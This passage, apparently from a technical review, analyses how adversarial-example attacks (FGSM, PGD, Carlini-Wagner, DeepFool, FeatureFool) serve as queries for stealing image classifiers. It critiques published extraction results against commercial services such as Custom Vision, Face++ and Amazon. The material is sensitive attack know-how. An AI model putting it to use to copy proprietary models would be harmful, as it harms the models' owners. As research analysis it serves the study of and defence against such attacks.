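
| Method | Queries | Neural network victim | Logistic regression victim | Decision tree victim |
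|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed step | 102,400 | 78.01% | 82.17% | 62.75% |
| Alternating step | 102,400 | 89.28% | 89.16% | 61.10% |
| Alternating step with reservoir sampling | 3,600 | 82.90% | 83.33% | 48.62% |

Reservoir sampling reduced the number of queries by a factor of 28, but it lowered fidelity by about six percentage points for the first two victims and by over twelve for the decision tree. The sampled attack still beat the fixed-step attack on the first two victims, but only because it also used the alternating step, which reverses the sign of λ every three rounds.

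According to the researchers, alternating helps because repeated steps in one direction push pixels beyond black or white, where the attacker has to clip them. It may also help because their formula uses the gradient of the substitute's output for the victim's label, whereas FGSM uses the gradient of the loss. If that output is a probability p, the usual loss is −ln p, so the two gradients point in opposite directions. Taken literally, a positive λ moves the input deeper into its class and only a negative λ moves it towards the boundary, so alternating the sign gives the attacker both kinds of query.

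### When the substitute's boundary is wrong

The substitute's gradients are only as useful as the substitute itself, which is very poor at first. After training on the seeds alone, the two substitutes in the MetaMind attack were 24.86% and 18.70% accurate, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

Suppose the bank decides on income alone, but the approved applicants in the attacker's small seed set also happen to have low debts. The substitute may learn to decide on debt alone. Its gradient with respect to income is then zero, so every adversarial query changes only the applicant's debt. The bank's answers don't change, and training on them eventually stops the substitute from relying on debt, but the attacker has used a round of queries without learning where the income threshold lies.

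Hosseini and colleagues point out that adversarial examples from such an early substitute don't lie on the victim's decision boundaries. They recommend training the substitute on unaltered data for a while before making any adversarial examples, then alternating between unaltered and adversarial data, since training only on adversarial examples makes the substitute worse on ordinary inputs. Their attack results for digits and traffic signs don't test this alternation, because the attacker does only the initial training and sends no queries.

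Better initial training can improve the substitute without more queries. Juuti and colleagues tuned how long and how fast the substitute trained, which raised its agreement with a digit classifier from 40.0% to 82.9% before they sent any synthetic queries. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) trains the substitute on a large set of generated images before querying the victim, so the attack doesn't rely on an untrained substitute's gradients. The attacker then sends the victim a class-balanced selection of those images, once each, to get hard labels.

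Liu and colleagues also say the weakness of adversarial queries is that the substitute is poorly trained. Their method blends pairs of generated images to make inputs that may lie between classes. The blending needs no gradients, but the substitute still helps train the image generator.

### When the queries overlap

Even with a reasonable substitute, repeated steps can produce nearly the same queries. The method moves every input in the training set, including the seeds it moved in earlier rounds. If retraining doesn't change the direction of the gradient, moving a seed again produces the same query.

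Most of the training set can end up being duplicates. Suppose the direction never changes and the inputs don't cross a boundary. After ten rounds, one seed has become 1,024 entries but only 11 distinct inputs (the original and the points one to ten steps away). A hundred seeds would give 102,400 entries but only 1,100 distinct inputs.

Crossing a boundary can make the overlap worse. If one step takes a picture from "shirt" to "coat" and the victim confirms the new label, the next step pushes the picture away from "coat", which can return it to where it started. Retraining normally changes the gradients enough to prevent exact repetition, but Juuti and colleagues show the same effect in a small two-dimensional example, where FGSM produces no new points after the first step.

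They counter it by choosing a target class at random and moving the input towards that class:

x′ = x − λ · sign(∇ₓL(x, c))

The minus sign lowers the loss for the chosen class c. For a digit classifier, each picture has nine possible targets, so its copies can move in different directions instead of all moving toward the nearest boundary. Juuti and colleagues also split the step into smaller ones and recalculate the gradient each time, which varies how much individual pixels change.

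Random targets allow more than one new query per input. Juuti and colleagues quadruple the number of inputs each round, which takes 100 seeds to 102,400 queries in five rounds instead of ten. The attacker gets more varied queries per round but fewer chances to retrain the substitute before choosing the next ones. On the digit classifier, random targets raised agreement by less than one percentage point over ordinary FGSM, so overlap may have mattered less there than the two-dimensional example suggests.

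### What the victim's answer changes

If an adversarial query fails to transfer, the substitute and the victim disagree on it. How much this corrects the substitute depends on how confident the substitute was in its prediction.

With hard labels, the usual training loss for one input is −ln p, where p is the substitute's probability for the label the victim returns. Suppose the attacker alters a picture of a shirt until the substitute gives "coat" 95% and "shirt" 4%. The loss is 3.2 if the victim returns "shirt", but only 0.05 if it returns "coat", in which case the query has little effect on training. For a picture just over the substitute's boundary, with 55% for "coat" and 44% for "shirt", the losses are 0.60 and 0.82, so either label is useful.

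A large correction to the substitute doesn't necessarily reveal where the victim's boundary is. If a weak substitute changes its prediction after a tiny alteration and the victim doesn't, the attacker learns only that the victim's label stays the same a short distance from the seed. The attacker might have guessed this already, since a tiny alteration rarely changes what a picture shows.

### Why returns should fall

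As the substitute improves, mismatches become harder to find. Suppose the bank approves incomes above 0.64 and the substitute's threshold is 0.60. The attacker takes refused applicants with incomes spread evenly from 0.50 to 0.60 and adds 0.1 to each. The new incomes run from 0.60 to 0.70, and the bank refuses those below 0.64, so 40% of its answers contradict the substitute. If retraining moves the substitute's threshold to 0.63, the same procedure yields contradictions only 10% of the time, and at 0.639 only 1% of the time.

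In this example, the share of contradictions is the gap between the thresholds divided by λ. If 100 queries produce 40 corrections and the gap then shrinks to a quarter of its size, the next 200 queries produce 20. When the substitute's threshold is too high instead of too low, the attacker finds the error by lowering the incomes of approved applicants, and the same calculation applies.

Deep networks have no single gap to measure, but the same reasoning should apply if their boundaries become more alike. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on adversarial examples, notes that the transfer rate improves as the substitute learns the victim's boundary more accurately. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) relies on the same intuition for models from neighbouring stages of training. When more examples transfer, the substitute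 has fewer mismatches with the victim to correct.

Taking smaller steps as the gap closes, much as bisection does, may not keep producing mismatches, because a step of 0.01 can only move an applicant across the threshold if the applicant is already within 0.01 of it. Papernot and colleagues tried shrinking the step size λ from round to round and found no substantial improvement.

The MetaMind attacks give mixed evidence of diminishing returns. With seeds from MNIST, accuracy rose by 16.5, 24.0, 9.5 and 5.5 percentage points in the first four rounds, fell by 1.2 in the fifth and rose by 2.0 in the sixth, even though each round used twice as many new queries as the one before. With the hand-drawn seeds, the two largest gains came in the last two rounds.

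In the first attack, the substitute levelled off at about 81% accuracy while the victim was at 95%, so the two models still disagreed on at least about 14% of ordinary digits. Convergence therefore can't fully explain the slowdown. The new queries were correcting few of the remaining errors. Overlapping queries or too narrow a set of seeds could have caused this, and in either case the attacker would need different queries, not just more of them.

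## How do PGD, Carlini-Wagner and other attacks differ as sources of queries?

Attacks that take many small steps give the attacker more control than FGSM's single fixed step. PGD moves an input as far into the wrong class as the perturbation budget allows, while the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool search for the smallest change that alters the prediction. All three use only the substitute model, but a query's usefulness also depends on where the victim's decision boundary lies.

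In a simple example, the substitute and the victim each answer "yes" or "no" from two features, x and y. The substitute answers "yes" when 3x + 4y − 5 is positive, and the victim answers "yes" when 3x + 4y − 4.5 is positive. Their boundaries are parallel lines 0.1 apart. Between the lines, the substitute answers "no" and the victim answers "yes". The attacker starts at (2, 1), where both answer "yes", and uses the substitute to choose a query.

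### PGD and iterative FGSM

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use projected gradient descent (PGD) to find the change that raises a model's loss the most without altering any pixel by more than ε. This kind of limit, on the largest change to any single pixel, is a limit on the L∞ distance. The attack starts from a random point within the limit and repeats this step:

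xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, c)))

Here c is the label of the original input, α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel past the limit back to the limit.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced iterative FGSM in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). It is almost identical to PGD but starts from the original input. They changed each pixel by one shade out of 256 per step and ran 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16, enough for the example to reach the edge of the allowed region. Both attacks keep running after the prediction changes.

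In the two-line example, lowering either feature raises the substitute's loss. PGD with ε = 1 therefore lowers both features by 1 and ends at (1, 0). The substitute's score there is −2 and the victim's is −1.5, so both models output "no" and the query doesn't correct the substitute.

A smaller budget ε could have exposed the disagreement. The substitute's answer changes once both features have fallen by 5/7, or about 0.71, and the victim's changes at 5.5/7, or about 0.79. Only an ε between those values puts the final point between the lines, but the attacker doesn't know the upper value. It would be easier to stop PGD as soon as the substitute's answer changes. In this example, any step size below 0.07 would then produce a point between the lines.

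Deep networks have no such simple geometry, but PGD appears to overshoot on them as well. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) tracked the average loss over 20 PGD steps with ε = 0.1. On a normally trained network, the loss climbed rapidly and the attack eventually fooled the network on nearly every input. The loss rose much less on two networks that had learned to resist adversarial examples. A high loss means that the network gives the original class a very low probability, although it doesn't measure distance. Attackers usually train their substitutes in the normal way, so PGD is likely to overshoot unless they stop early or choose a small ε.

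Extraction experiments have used very different perturbation budgets. In *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, Moshruba and Parsa (2026) extracted both ordinary networks and spiking networks, which pass signals as pulses. They set ε to 8/255 for queries that only had to leave their original class and to 64/255 for queries aimed at a randomly chosen class. The larger budget can move an image to a distant class, but it also allows more overshooting when the chosen class is nearby.

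### The Carlini-Wagner attack and its confidence parameter

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made the size of the change part of what the attack minimises. Their L2 attack, which uses ordinary straight-line distance, looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

Here t is the attacker's target class, and the Z values are the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. The function f falls as the target's logit rises relative to the highest other logit, but stops falling once the target leads by κ. Increasing the lead further only adds distance, so the search ends up with a lead of about κ.

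The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the search barely changes the original picture. If it is too large, the search moves to the target class as quickly as possible, regardless of distance. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that works is usually a good choice, and they look for it with a form of binary search.

A lead of κ means that the substitute assigns the target class e^κ times the probability of the next most likely class. The two classes are equally likely at κ = 0, while the ratio is about 20 at κ = 3 and nearly 500 million at κ = 20. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for their main attacks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, points out that a further slight change may undo the misclassification at that setting.

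The attacker doesn't have to choose a target class. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library of attacks and defences, describes an untargeted version that succeeds when any other class scores κ higher than the original one. This suits an attacker who wants to reach the nearest part of the substitute's boundary, whichever class is on the other side.

In the two-line example, suppose the substitute's score is the difference between its "yes" and "no" logits. With κ = 0.3, the attack ends at (1.364, 0.152), where the substitute answers "no" and the victim answers "yes". With κ = 1, it ends at (1.28, 0.04), where both answer "no". The attack reaches the victim's line at κ = 0.5, so any positive κ below 0.5 produces a correction.

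Queries this close to a boundary are sensitive to rounding. The attack treats pixel brightness as continuous, but an ordinary image file has only 256 levels per colour. Carlini and Wagner round each pixel and, if the image is no longer adversarial, repair it by changing one pixel at a time. An attacker who skips the repair may send an image that falls back on the original side of the substitute's boundary.

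### DeepFool

DeepFool approaches the boundary by treating the network as linear, taking a step and then checking again. If f is a two-class model's score, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, calculate the step as

r = −f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂² · ∇f(x)

For a linear model, this reaches the nearest point on the boundary in one step. At (2, 1), the substitute's score is 5 and its gradient is (3, 4), whose squared length is 25. The step is therefore −(5/25) · (3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8), which leads to (1.4, 0.2), where the substitute's score is zero.

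A deep network isn't linear, so the first step usually misses the boundary. DeepFool recalculates the score and gradient at the new point and repeats until the prediction changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to each rival class at every step and moves towards the nearest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then lengthen the total change by 2%, because the search often ends on the boundary. In the example, this moves the query to (1.388, 0.184), where the substitute's score is −0.1 but the victim's is still 0.4, so the victim's answer corrects the substitute.

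DeepFool doesn't always find the nearest boundary. On MNIST, its examples were on average 2.11 from the original picture, compared with 1.36 for Carlini and Wagner's attack on the easiest target class. On CIFAR-10, the distances were 0.85 and 0.17. For extraction, these distances matter less than how far an example goes past the boundary, and DeepFool can stop shortly after crossing even when it reaches a more distant part of the boundary.

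*A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses DeepFool in a strategy for choosing which inputs to label, rather than to create the queries.

### Attacks on internal features

Each layer of a neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, which later layers use to choose a class. The network will probably assign two images with similar features to the same class. Feature-level attacks alter a source image until its features resemble those of a guide image from another class.

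Yu and colleagues tested two such attacks as sources of queries in *CloudLeak*. One is FeatureAdversary, which they attribute to Sabour and colleagues. It minimises D(φ(x′), φ(g)), where φ gives the features at a chosen layer, D measures the distance between them and g is the guide picture. A limit η restricts how much x′ can differ from the source. If the features matched exactly, the later layers would produce the same output for the query as for the guide, so the model would misclassify the query as the guide's class, with the same confidence as for the guide. The limit usually prevents an exact match, but the objective does not keep the example near the boundary.

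FeatureFool, which Yu and colleagues designed themselves, adds a triplet loss, so called because it compares three pictures. For a source picture s, it minimises

d(x′, s) + λ · max(D(φ(x′), φ(g)) − D(φ(x′), φ(s)) + M, 0)

The second term reaches zero when the altered picture's features are closer to the guide than to the source by at least the margin M. Suppose the features lie on a line, with the source at 0 and the guide at 10. A margin of 0 requires the altered picture to reach 5, a margin of 2 requires 6, and a margin of 6 requires 8. Yu and colleagues set M to 0.5 minus the average feature distance between pictures in the source class, so a class whose pictures vary widely gets a smaller margin, which can be negative.

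Yu and colleagues say Carlini-Wagner and FeatureFool queries gave better results than PGD queries because their parameters, κ and M, control how confidently the substitute misclassifies an example. This is plausible for κ, which applies directly to the scores that decide the label, but less so for M, which applies to features at an earlier layer. If the substitute's label changes at 7 on the line above, for example, a margin of 2 can leave the altered picture at 6, still in its original class. They also compared complete attacks that differ in several ways, so their results can't show how much either parameter contributed.

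### Fooling a model and questioning it

The table gives the results for the two-line example. A positive score means "yes".

| Query | Substitute's score | Victim's score | Does the answer correct the substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool: (1.388, 0.184) | −0.1 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0.3: (1.364, 0.152) | −0.3 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 1: (1.28, 0.04) | −1 | −0.5 | No |
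| PGD, ε = 1: (1, 0) | −2 | −1.5 | No |

An attack that is good at fooling a model may still produce poor queries for extraction. The last two queries would be the best choices for fooling the victim because they change its answer, but that answer only confirms what the substitute already predicted.

Carlini and Wagner's experiments suggest that this also applies to neural networks. They trained two digit classifiers, each on half of the MNIST training data, and tested whether adversarial examples made against one would fool the other. As κ increased from 0 to 20, the transfer rate rose steadily to nearly 100%. If one of these models were the substitute and the other the victim, examples with κ = 20 would reveal almost no errors in the substitute. But the two models were trained independently, so the κ at which examples stop revealing errors could be quite different for a substitute trained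 on its victim's outputs.

Going far past the boundary can still be useful when the substitute is badly wrong. Suppose the victim's boundary is 3x + 4y − 2 = 0 instead. The victim now answers "yes" at both the DeepFool point and the PGD point, so both queries expose an error. If the attacker knows that the boundaries are parallel, they learn from the DeepFool query only that the victim's constant is below 4.9, but from the PGD query that it is below 3. The substitute's constant is 5, so the PGD query rules out a range 20 times as wide (2 versus 0.1).

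This suggests starting with a large κ or ε and reducing it as the substitute improves, as in bisection, although Papernot and colleagues found no substantial improvement from shrinking the step.

The direction of the substitute's error also matters. If the victim's boundary were 3x + 4y − 5.5 = 0, a query moved from (2, 1) toward the substitute's boundary would cross the victim's first. Every adversarial example made from (2, 1) would then get "no" from both models, whatever confidence the attack aimed for. To expose the error, the attacker would have to stop just short of the substitute's boundary, for example at (1.412, 0.216), or start from an input on the other side.

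Yu and colleagues describe an ideal query set that includes inputs on both sides of the decision boundary. Some are adversarial examples that have barely crossed it, and others keep their original label but with minimal confidence. Most attacks are designed to produce only the adversarial examples.

### Boundary points that are too alike

Queries very close to the boundary can also be too similar. In the two-line example, the starting points (2, 1), (2.6, 1.8) and (3.2, 2.6) all have the same nearest point on the substitute's boundary, (1.4, 0.2). Carlini-Wagner with a fixed κ turns all three into the same query, and DeepFool makes them nearly identical. PGD with ε = 1 shifts all three by the same amount, so they stay apart, but only the first crosses the boundary.

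One correction at (1.4, 0.2) is nearly enough when the boundaries are parallel. If the victim's line were tilted, the attacker would need corrections at widely separated points to find the tilt. A deep network also needs widely separated corrections, because its boundary can be wrong in many places.

The attacker can get more variety by changing the start or the target. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses were very similar, but the examples were about as far apart as random points within the allowed region. One seed can therefore yield many distinct PGD queries, though most will probably have the same overshooting problem. Carlini and Wagner also recommend several random starts, but their aim is to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution and missing a closer example.

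Juuti and colleagues chose target classes at random to reduce overlap between queries. Doing the same could help with the Carlini-Wagner attack, since each target class gives it a different optimization problem.

Yu and colleagues warn that earlier methods of choosing uncertain inputs often picked boundary points that were too similar to make a good training set. They say adversarial examples increase variety, but their procedure also draws a new set of images to alter in each round, whereas Papernot and colleagues' loop keeps altering descendants of the same seeds. Some of the variety in *CloudLeak*'s queries must therefore come from the additional natural images, which an attacker with only a few seeds wouldn't have.

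They also blame excessive similarity between queries for the poor performance of an attack by Tramèr and colleagues, which searches along lines for points near the substitute's boundary. But as Juuti and colleagues describe it, that attack also uses no natural images, and the first quarter of its queries are random points from the whole input space. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of clustered queries from that of unrealistic ones.

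Even adversarial queries that start from real pictures can be unrealistic. Kurakin and colleagues found that one-step FGSM with a large ε made images unrecognisable to people, while iterative methods made finer changes that left the content intact. Yu and colleagues suggest that feature-level attacks may add larger perturbations, which move examples away from the boundary and pollute the training set.

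Minimising the distance doesn't guarantee a realistic image either. Carlini and Wagner started from a completely black image and found the smallest change that would make a classifier label it as each digit. None of the results looked like the intended digit, although an earlier, weaker attack had produced recognisable shapes for 0, 2, 3 and 5. A more efficient attack can exploit patterns that mean nothing to a person. Correcting the copied model on such patterns, as on random noise, may not improve its fidelity on the pictures that customers send.

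### Computing cost per query

A slower attack takes more computation but no extra victim queries. Kurakin and colleagues note that FGSM needs only one gradient calculation. Their iterative version needs 10 for ε = 8, and a 20-step PGD attack needs 20 for each starting point.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed DeepFool against FGSM and an older attack that uses L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method. They ran the first two networks below on a 2015 laptop and the third on a graphics card.

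| Network and data | FGSM | DeepFool | L-BFGS attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20 ms | 110 ms | over 4 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 180 ms | 1,100 ms | over 50 s |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 80 ms | 800 ms | not reported |

At the GoogLeNet speeds, generating 3,000 queries would take about 4 minutes with FGSM and 40 minutes with DeepFool. FeatureFool also uses L-BFGS, so it may be much slower than DeepFool, but these timings don't apply to it directly because its objective is different.

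The Carlini-Wagner attack takes more computation. When comparing versions of it, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each example and ran 10,000 optimisation steps for each value, or 200,000 steps per example. They say their attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than iterative FGSM. The gap with iterative FGSM would be larger for an extraction attacker who fixes ε in advance, because Carlini and Wagner's version of iterative FGSM also searched for the smallest ε that worked.

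No attack Carlini and Wagner tested took longer than a few minutes per example. At three minutes each, generating 3,000 queries one at a time would take 150 hours. Running hundreds at once on a graphics card made their L2 attack 10 to 100 times faster. Yu and colleagues paid $7.65 for 2,550 queries to a flower classifier on Microsoft's service. At that price, generating the queries could cost more than sending them, so the extra computing makes most sense when detection or a strict query limit keeps the attacker from sending more.

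Much of the Carlini-Wagner attack's computation goes toward precision that extraction may not need. Carlini and Wagner report that 1,000 steps were enough to get within 5% of the best result 92% of the time, so an attacker could cut most runs to a tenth of their length. A query can expose an error in the substitute wherever the substitute and the target disagree, even if it isn't the closest possible adversarial example. DeepFool, or PGD that stops when the label changes, may therefore provide much of the same benefit with far less computation.

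## How much fidelity do adversarial queries add in experiments?

At the largest query budgets in the *CloudLeak* experiments on commercial image services, substitutes trained on PGD queries were 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the same number of unaltered images. Carlini-Wagner queries added 5 to 14 points. Researchers who measured fidelity instead of accuracy have found less consistent gains, and sometimes losses. In several experiments, the attacker's training method and supply of real images mattered more than how the attacker altered the images.

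### CloudLeak on four commercial classifiers

Yu and colleagues built two of their victims by uploading labelled photographs to Microsoft's Custom Vision service. One recognised the 43 kinds of traffic sign in GTSRB, a standard set of photographs, and the other recognised 102 kinds of flower. The other two victims were ready-made: Clarifai's two-class filter for "not safe for work" (NSFW) images and a Face++ model that recognises seven facial emotions.

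The attacker alters a new batch of natural images in each round. The substitutes were large networks that other researchers had already trained on public images. The one for emotions, for example, had been trained to recognise 2,622 people. For comparison, Yu and colleagues also trained substitutes on random unaltered images from a related source. The table shows each substitute's task accuracy, with the victim's accuracy in brackets.

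| Victim | Queries | Random images | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | FeatureFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (77.93%) | 430 | 10.21% | 10.49% | 12.10% | 15.96% |
| | 1,290 | 45.30% | 59.91% | 61.25% | 66.91% |
| | 2,150 | 70.03% | 72.20% | 74.94% | 76.05% |
| Flowers (90.69%) | 510 | 26.27% | 27.84% | 29.41% | 31.86% |
| | 1,530 | 64.02% | 68.14% | 69.22% | 72.35% |
| | 2,550 | 79.22% | 83.24% | 89.20% | 88.14% |
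| NSFW (92.10%) | 500 | 65.10% | 66.20% | 71.50% | 76.20% |
| | 1,000 | 72.30% | 74.90% | 85.10% | 87.10% |
| | 1,500 | 76.10% | 78.50% | 89.70% | 91.60% |
| Emotions (72.10%) | 680 | 26.10% | 30.19% | 42.08% | 44.00% |
| | 1,360 | 43.14% | 50.19% | 67.23% | 65.33% |
| | 2,000 | 58.10% | 62.00% | 71.19% | 70.76% |

All three attacks beat random images in every row. At the largest budgets, PGD's gain over random images ranged from 2.2 points (traffic signs) to 4.0 points (flowers). Carlini-Wagner gained from 4.9 points (traffic signs) to 13.6 points (NSFW), and FeatureFool from 6.0 points (traffic signs) to 15.5 points (NSFW). FeatureAdversary, the other feature-level attack, gained only 1.3 to 6.0 points.

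The gains on traffic signs were largest at the middle budget. FeatureFool was ahead of random images by 5.8 points at 430 queries, 21.6 at 1,290 and 6.0 at 2,150. At 430 queries, the substitutes were all at most 16% accurate, so their gradients were probably a poor guide to the victim's boundary. At 2,150 queries, even the substitute trained on random images was within 8 points of the victim, which left little room for improvement.

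Yu and colleagues conclude that the advantage of adversarial queries shrinks as the number of queries grows. The second half of the traffic-sign and emotion results fits this conclusion, but on flowers and NSFW images the gains from Carlini-Wagner and FeatureFool kept increasing up to the largest query budget.

Even on traffic signs, the shrinking lead of adversarial queries over random images is partly a ceiling effect. At 1,290 queries, Carlini-Wagner closed 49% of the accuracy gap between the random-image substitute and the victim. At 2,150 queries, it closed 62% of a smaller gap, although its lead in percentage points had fallen by more than two-thirds. But PGD's share fell from 45% to 27%.

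### Accuracy gains and fidelity gains

Yu and colleagues say that adversarial queries also improved agreement with the victim, but their table reports task accuracy, which only bounds fidelity. On NSFW images, the victim was 92.10% accurate and the random-image substitute 76.10%, so their fidelity must lie between 68.2% and 84.0%. For the FeatureFool substitute, the range is 83.7% to 99.5%. Fidelity could therefore have risen by anywhere from about zero to 31 points, though a gain near zero is unlikely because both substitutes learned from the victim's answers. On traffic signs, the ranges overlap almost completely, at 48–92% and 54–98%.

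The traffic-sign victim was also wrong on more than a fifth of the test images. This makes its accuracy figures harder to interpret, because a substitute can come close to the victim's accuracy while making many mistakes the victim doesn't. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reports that substitutes reach higher fidelity when the victim is more accurate. Repeated training runs of a substitute vary mainly in how well they reproduce the victim's mistakes.

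At least one later comparison, *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2023), seems to have confused fidelity with relative accuracy, the copy's accuracy divided by the victim's. It reports 81% fidelity and 58% accuracy for CloudLeak on the Face++ emotion model. These numbers match the baseline result for 2,000 random images, not the result for the adversarial attack. The baseline reached 58.10% accuracy, which is 80.58% of the victim's accuracy, and that ratio would equal fidelity only by coincidence.

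### How reliable are the CloudLeak gains?

Yu and colleagues give no error bars, and three of their four test sets contained only about 1,000 images. With 1,000 images, the difference between two accuracies near 77% has a standard error of about 1.9 points from the choice of images alone, or somewhat less if the two models tend to fail on the same images. Chance could therefore explain PGD's 2.4-point gain on NSFW images, but not Carlini-Wagner's 13.6-point gain. The traffic-sign test set had about 8,000 images, so the choice of images is less likely to explain PGD's 2.2-point gain there. These comparisons don't account for the variation between training runs that use different random choices.

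Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The flower victim model's accuracy is 92.01% in the text and 90.69% in the table. FeatureFool's accuracy on traffic signs at 2,150 queries is 76.05% in the table but 74.25% in a comparison with other attacks. At 1,290 queries, the two figures are 66.91% and 62.75%. These discrepancies are about as large as PGD's gains over random images.

Another problem is that the random-image baseline varied between services. Yu and colleagues uploaded the same flower dataset to Google's service and repeated the attack with 2,550 queries and the same type of substitute. FeatureFool again produced an accuracy of 88.14%, but random images reached only 60.10%, compared with 79.22% on Microsoft's service. Adversarial queries therefore led by 28 points on Google and 9 on Microsoft, entirely because of the baseline. The victims were about equally accurate,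 so it is hard to see why random images worked so much worse on Google.

The training procedure may also account for part of the gains. Yu and colleagues say the random-image substitutes learned from a single sampled dataset, while the adversarial substitutes trained over several rounds, each with new queries. A cleaner test would train both kinds of substitute in the same rounds and change only whether the attacker alters the images.

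### CloudLeak against earlier attacks

The same experiments compare FeatureFool with Jacobian-based augmentation, the method of Papernot and colleagues. On the flower victim, the Jacobian method needed 2,550 queries to reach 81.76% accuracy, while FeatureFool needed 2,000, about 22% fewer. Both methods alter images using the substitute's gradients, so this compares two kinds of adversarial query. FeatureFool also starts each query from a new natural image, so the saving may not come from how it alters the images.

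Yu and colleagues also list query counts from several papers: about 3,000 for their own attack, 7,000 for Papernot and colleagues, 66,000 for an attack by Correia-Silva and colleagues, 102,000 for Tramèr and colleagues, and 111,000 for Juuti and colleagues. These counts are not comparable, because each team used its queries on its own victims and the attacks were not run to the same fidelity on one victim. The large gaps between the counts therefore do not show that the advantage is much greater than 1.3 times.

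Juuti and colleagues worked under very different conditions from Yu and colleagues. They trained their substitutes from scratch and began with ten real images per class, whereas Yu and colleagues started from trained networks and used a fresh photograph for every query. Juuti and colleagues also chose their budget in advance, to see what a large number of queries could achieve. In Oliynyk and colleagues' grouping of attacks by query budget, Yu and colleagues' attack, CloudLeak, is in the lowest band, below 10,000 queries, and Juuti and colleagues' attack is above 100,000.

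### Testing CloudLeak's idea with fidelity

Liang and colleagues tested PGD and Carlini-Wagner queries on the facial-emotion services of Amazon and Face++, this time measuring fidelity. They used two sets of face photographs, RAFDB and FER+, and sent queries in batches of 64. By default, their substitutes started with random weights and learned from soft labels. The table shows fidelity on held-out images, with the reported variation.

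| Service and images | Queries | Unaltered images | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, RAFDB | 512 | 40.46 ± 0.39% | 36.97 ± 0.10% | 37.50 ± 0.22% |
| | 1,024 | 43.48 ± 0.47% | 41.66 ± 0.17% | 40.39 ± 0.45% |
| | 2,048 | 45.94 ± 3.81% | 42.92 ± 2.02% | 46.91 ± 2.94% |
| Amazon, FER+ | 512 | 35.32 ± 1.83% | 39.91 ± 0.20% | 41.52 ± 1.58% |
| | 1,024 | 41.50 ± 1.83% | 42.33 ± 0.02% | 46.40 ± 3.97% |
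| | 2,048 | 44.56 ± 0.20% | 49.35 ± 0.38% | 50.29 ± 0.32% |
| Face++, RAFDB | 512 | 40.92 ± 0.41% | 40.92 ± 1.27% | 35.07 ± 2.70% |
| | 1,024 | 44.65 ± 3.25% | 40.01 ± 0.19% | 41.09 ± 0.07% |
| | 2,048 | 47.91 ± 0.46% | 45.28 ± 0.18% | 45.48 ± 0.29% |

On FER+, adversarial queries raised fidelity by an average of 3.4 points with PGD and 5.6 with Carlini-Wagner, similar to CloudLeak's gains. On RAFDB, they lowered fidelity in ten of twelve comparisons, by up to 5.9 points. The choice of victim can't fully explain the difference, because both sets of results include Amazon's model. Liang and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples have little or even a negative effect on fidelity, contrary to earlier work.

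These results are weaker evidence against querying near the boundary than they seem. Liang and colleagues set the Carlini-Wagner confidence parameter κ to 40, twice the value at which Carlini and Wagner's digit examples transferred almost every time. Many of the queries therefore probably just confirmed what the substitute already predicted, and a test with κ near zero could have come out differently.

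Their baseline also varies between experiments. In a separate comparison, 2,048 unaltered FER+ images gave 59.66% fidelity on the same Amazon service, 15 points more than in the table and 9 points more than the best adversarial result there. Some training setting presumably differed, and that difference had a larger effect than switching from unaltered images to adversarial queries.

### Substitutes trained from scratch

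Juuti and colleagues studied an attacker who has few real images and no pretrained network. The victim models classified MNIST digits and GTSRB traffic signs, and were about 98% and 95% accurate. The attacker had ten seed images per class (100 digits or 430 traffic signs) and received hard labels in most experiments.

They measured agreement on the test set with a macro-averaged F-score instead of the plain share of matching predictions. For each class, precision is the share of the substitute's predictions of that class that match the victim's, and recall is the share of the victim's predictions of that class that the substitute reproduces. The F-score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and the macro average gives every class equal weight. Equal weighting matters for traffic signs because a substitute could match most of the victim's predictions overall while disagreeing with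 it on rare signs.

The table compares complete attacks. "Tuned" means the attacker used the seeds to search for good training settings. Targeted transferability is the share of adversarial examples that made the victim predict the attacker's chosen class.

| Attack | Agreement, digits | Agreement, traffic signs | Targeted transferability, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only, Papernot's training | 40.0% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
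| Seeds only, tuned training | 82.9% | 32.0% | 16.9% |
| Tramèr's line search | 6.3% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Papernot's method | 95.1% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| Iterative FGSM with random targets, tuned | 97.9% | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| Random colour shifts, tuned | not reported | 62.5% | 27.5% |

The last four attacks used 102,400 queries for digits and 110,880 for traffic signs. Compared with training on the seeds alone, adversarial queries raised agreement from 82.9% to 97.9% on digits and from 32.0% to 47.6% on traffic signs. But the attacker also sent hundreds of times as many queries, so these gains don't show that adversarial queries are better than the same number of other queries.

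The comparison with Papernot's method changes both the queries and the training, so Juuti and colleagues ran another test. They tuned the training of every substitute and varied only the method of making queries. The step size was 25.5/255 throughout.

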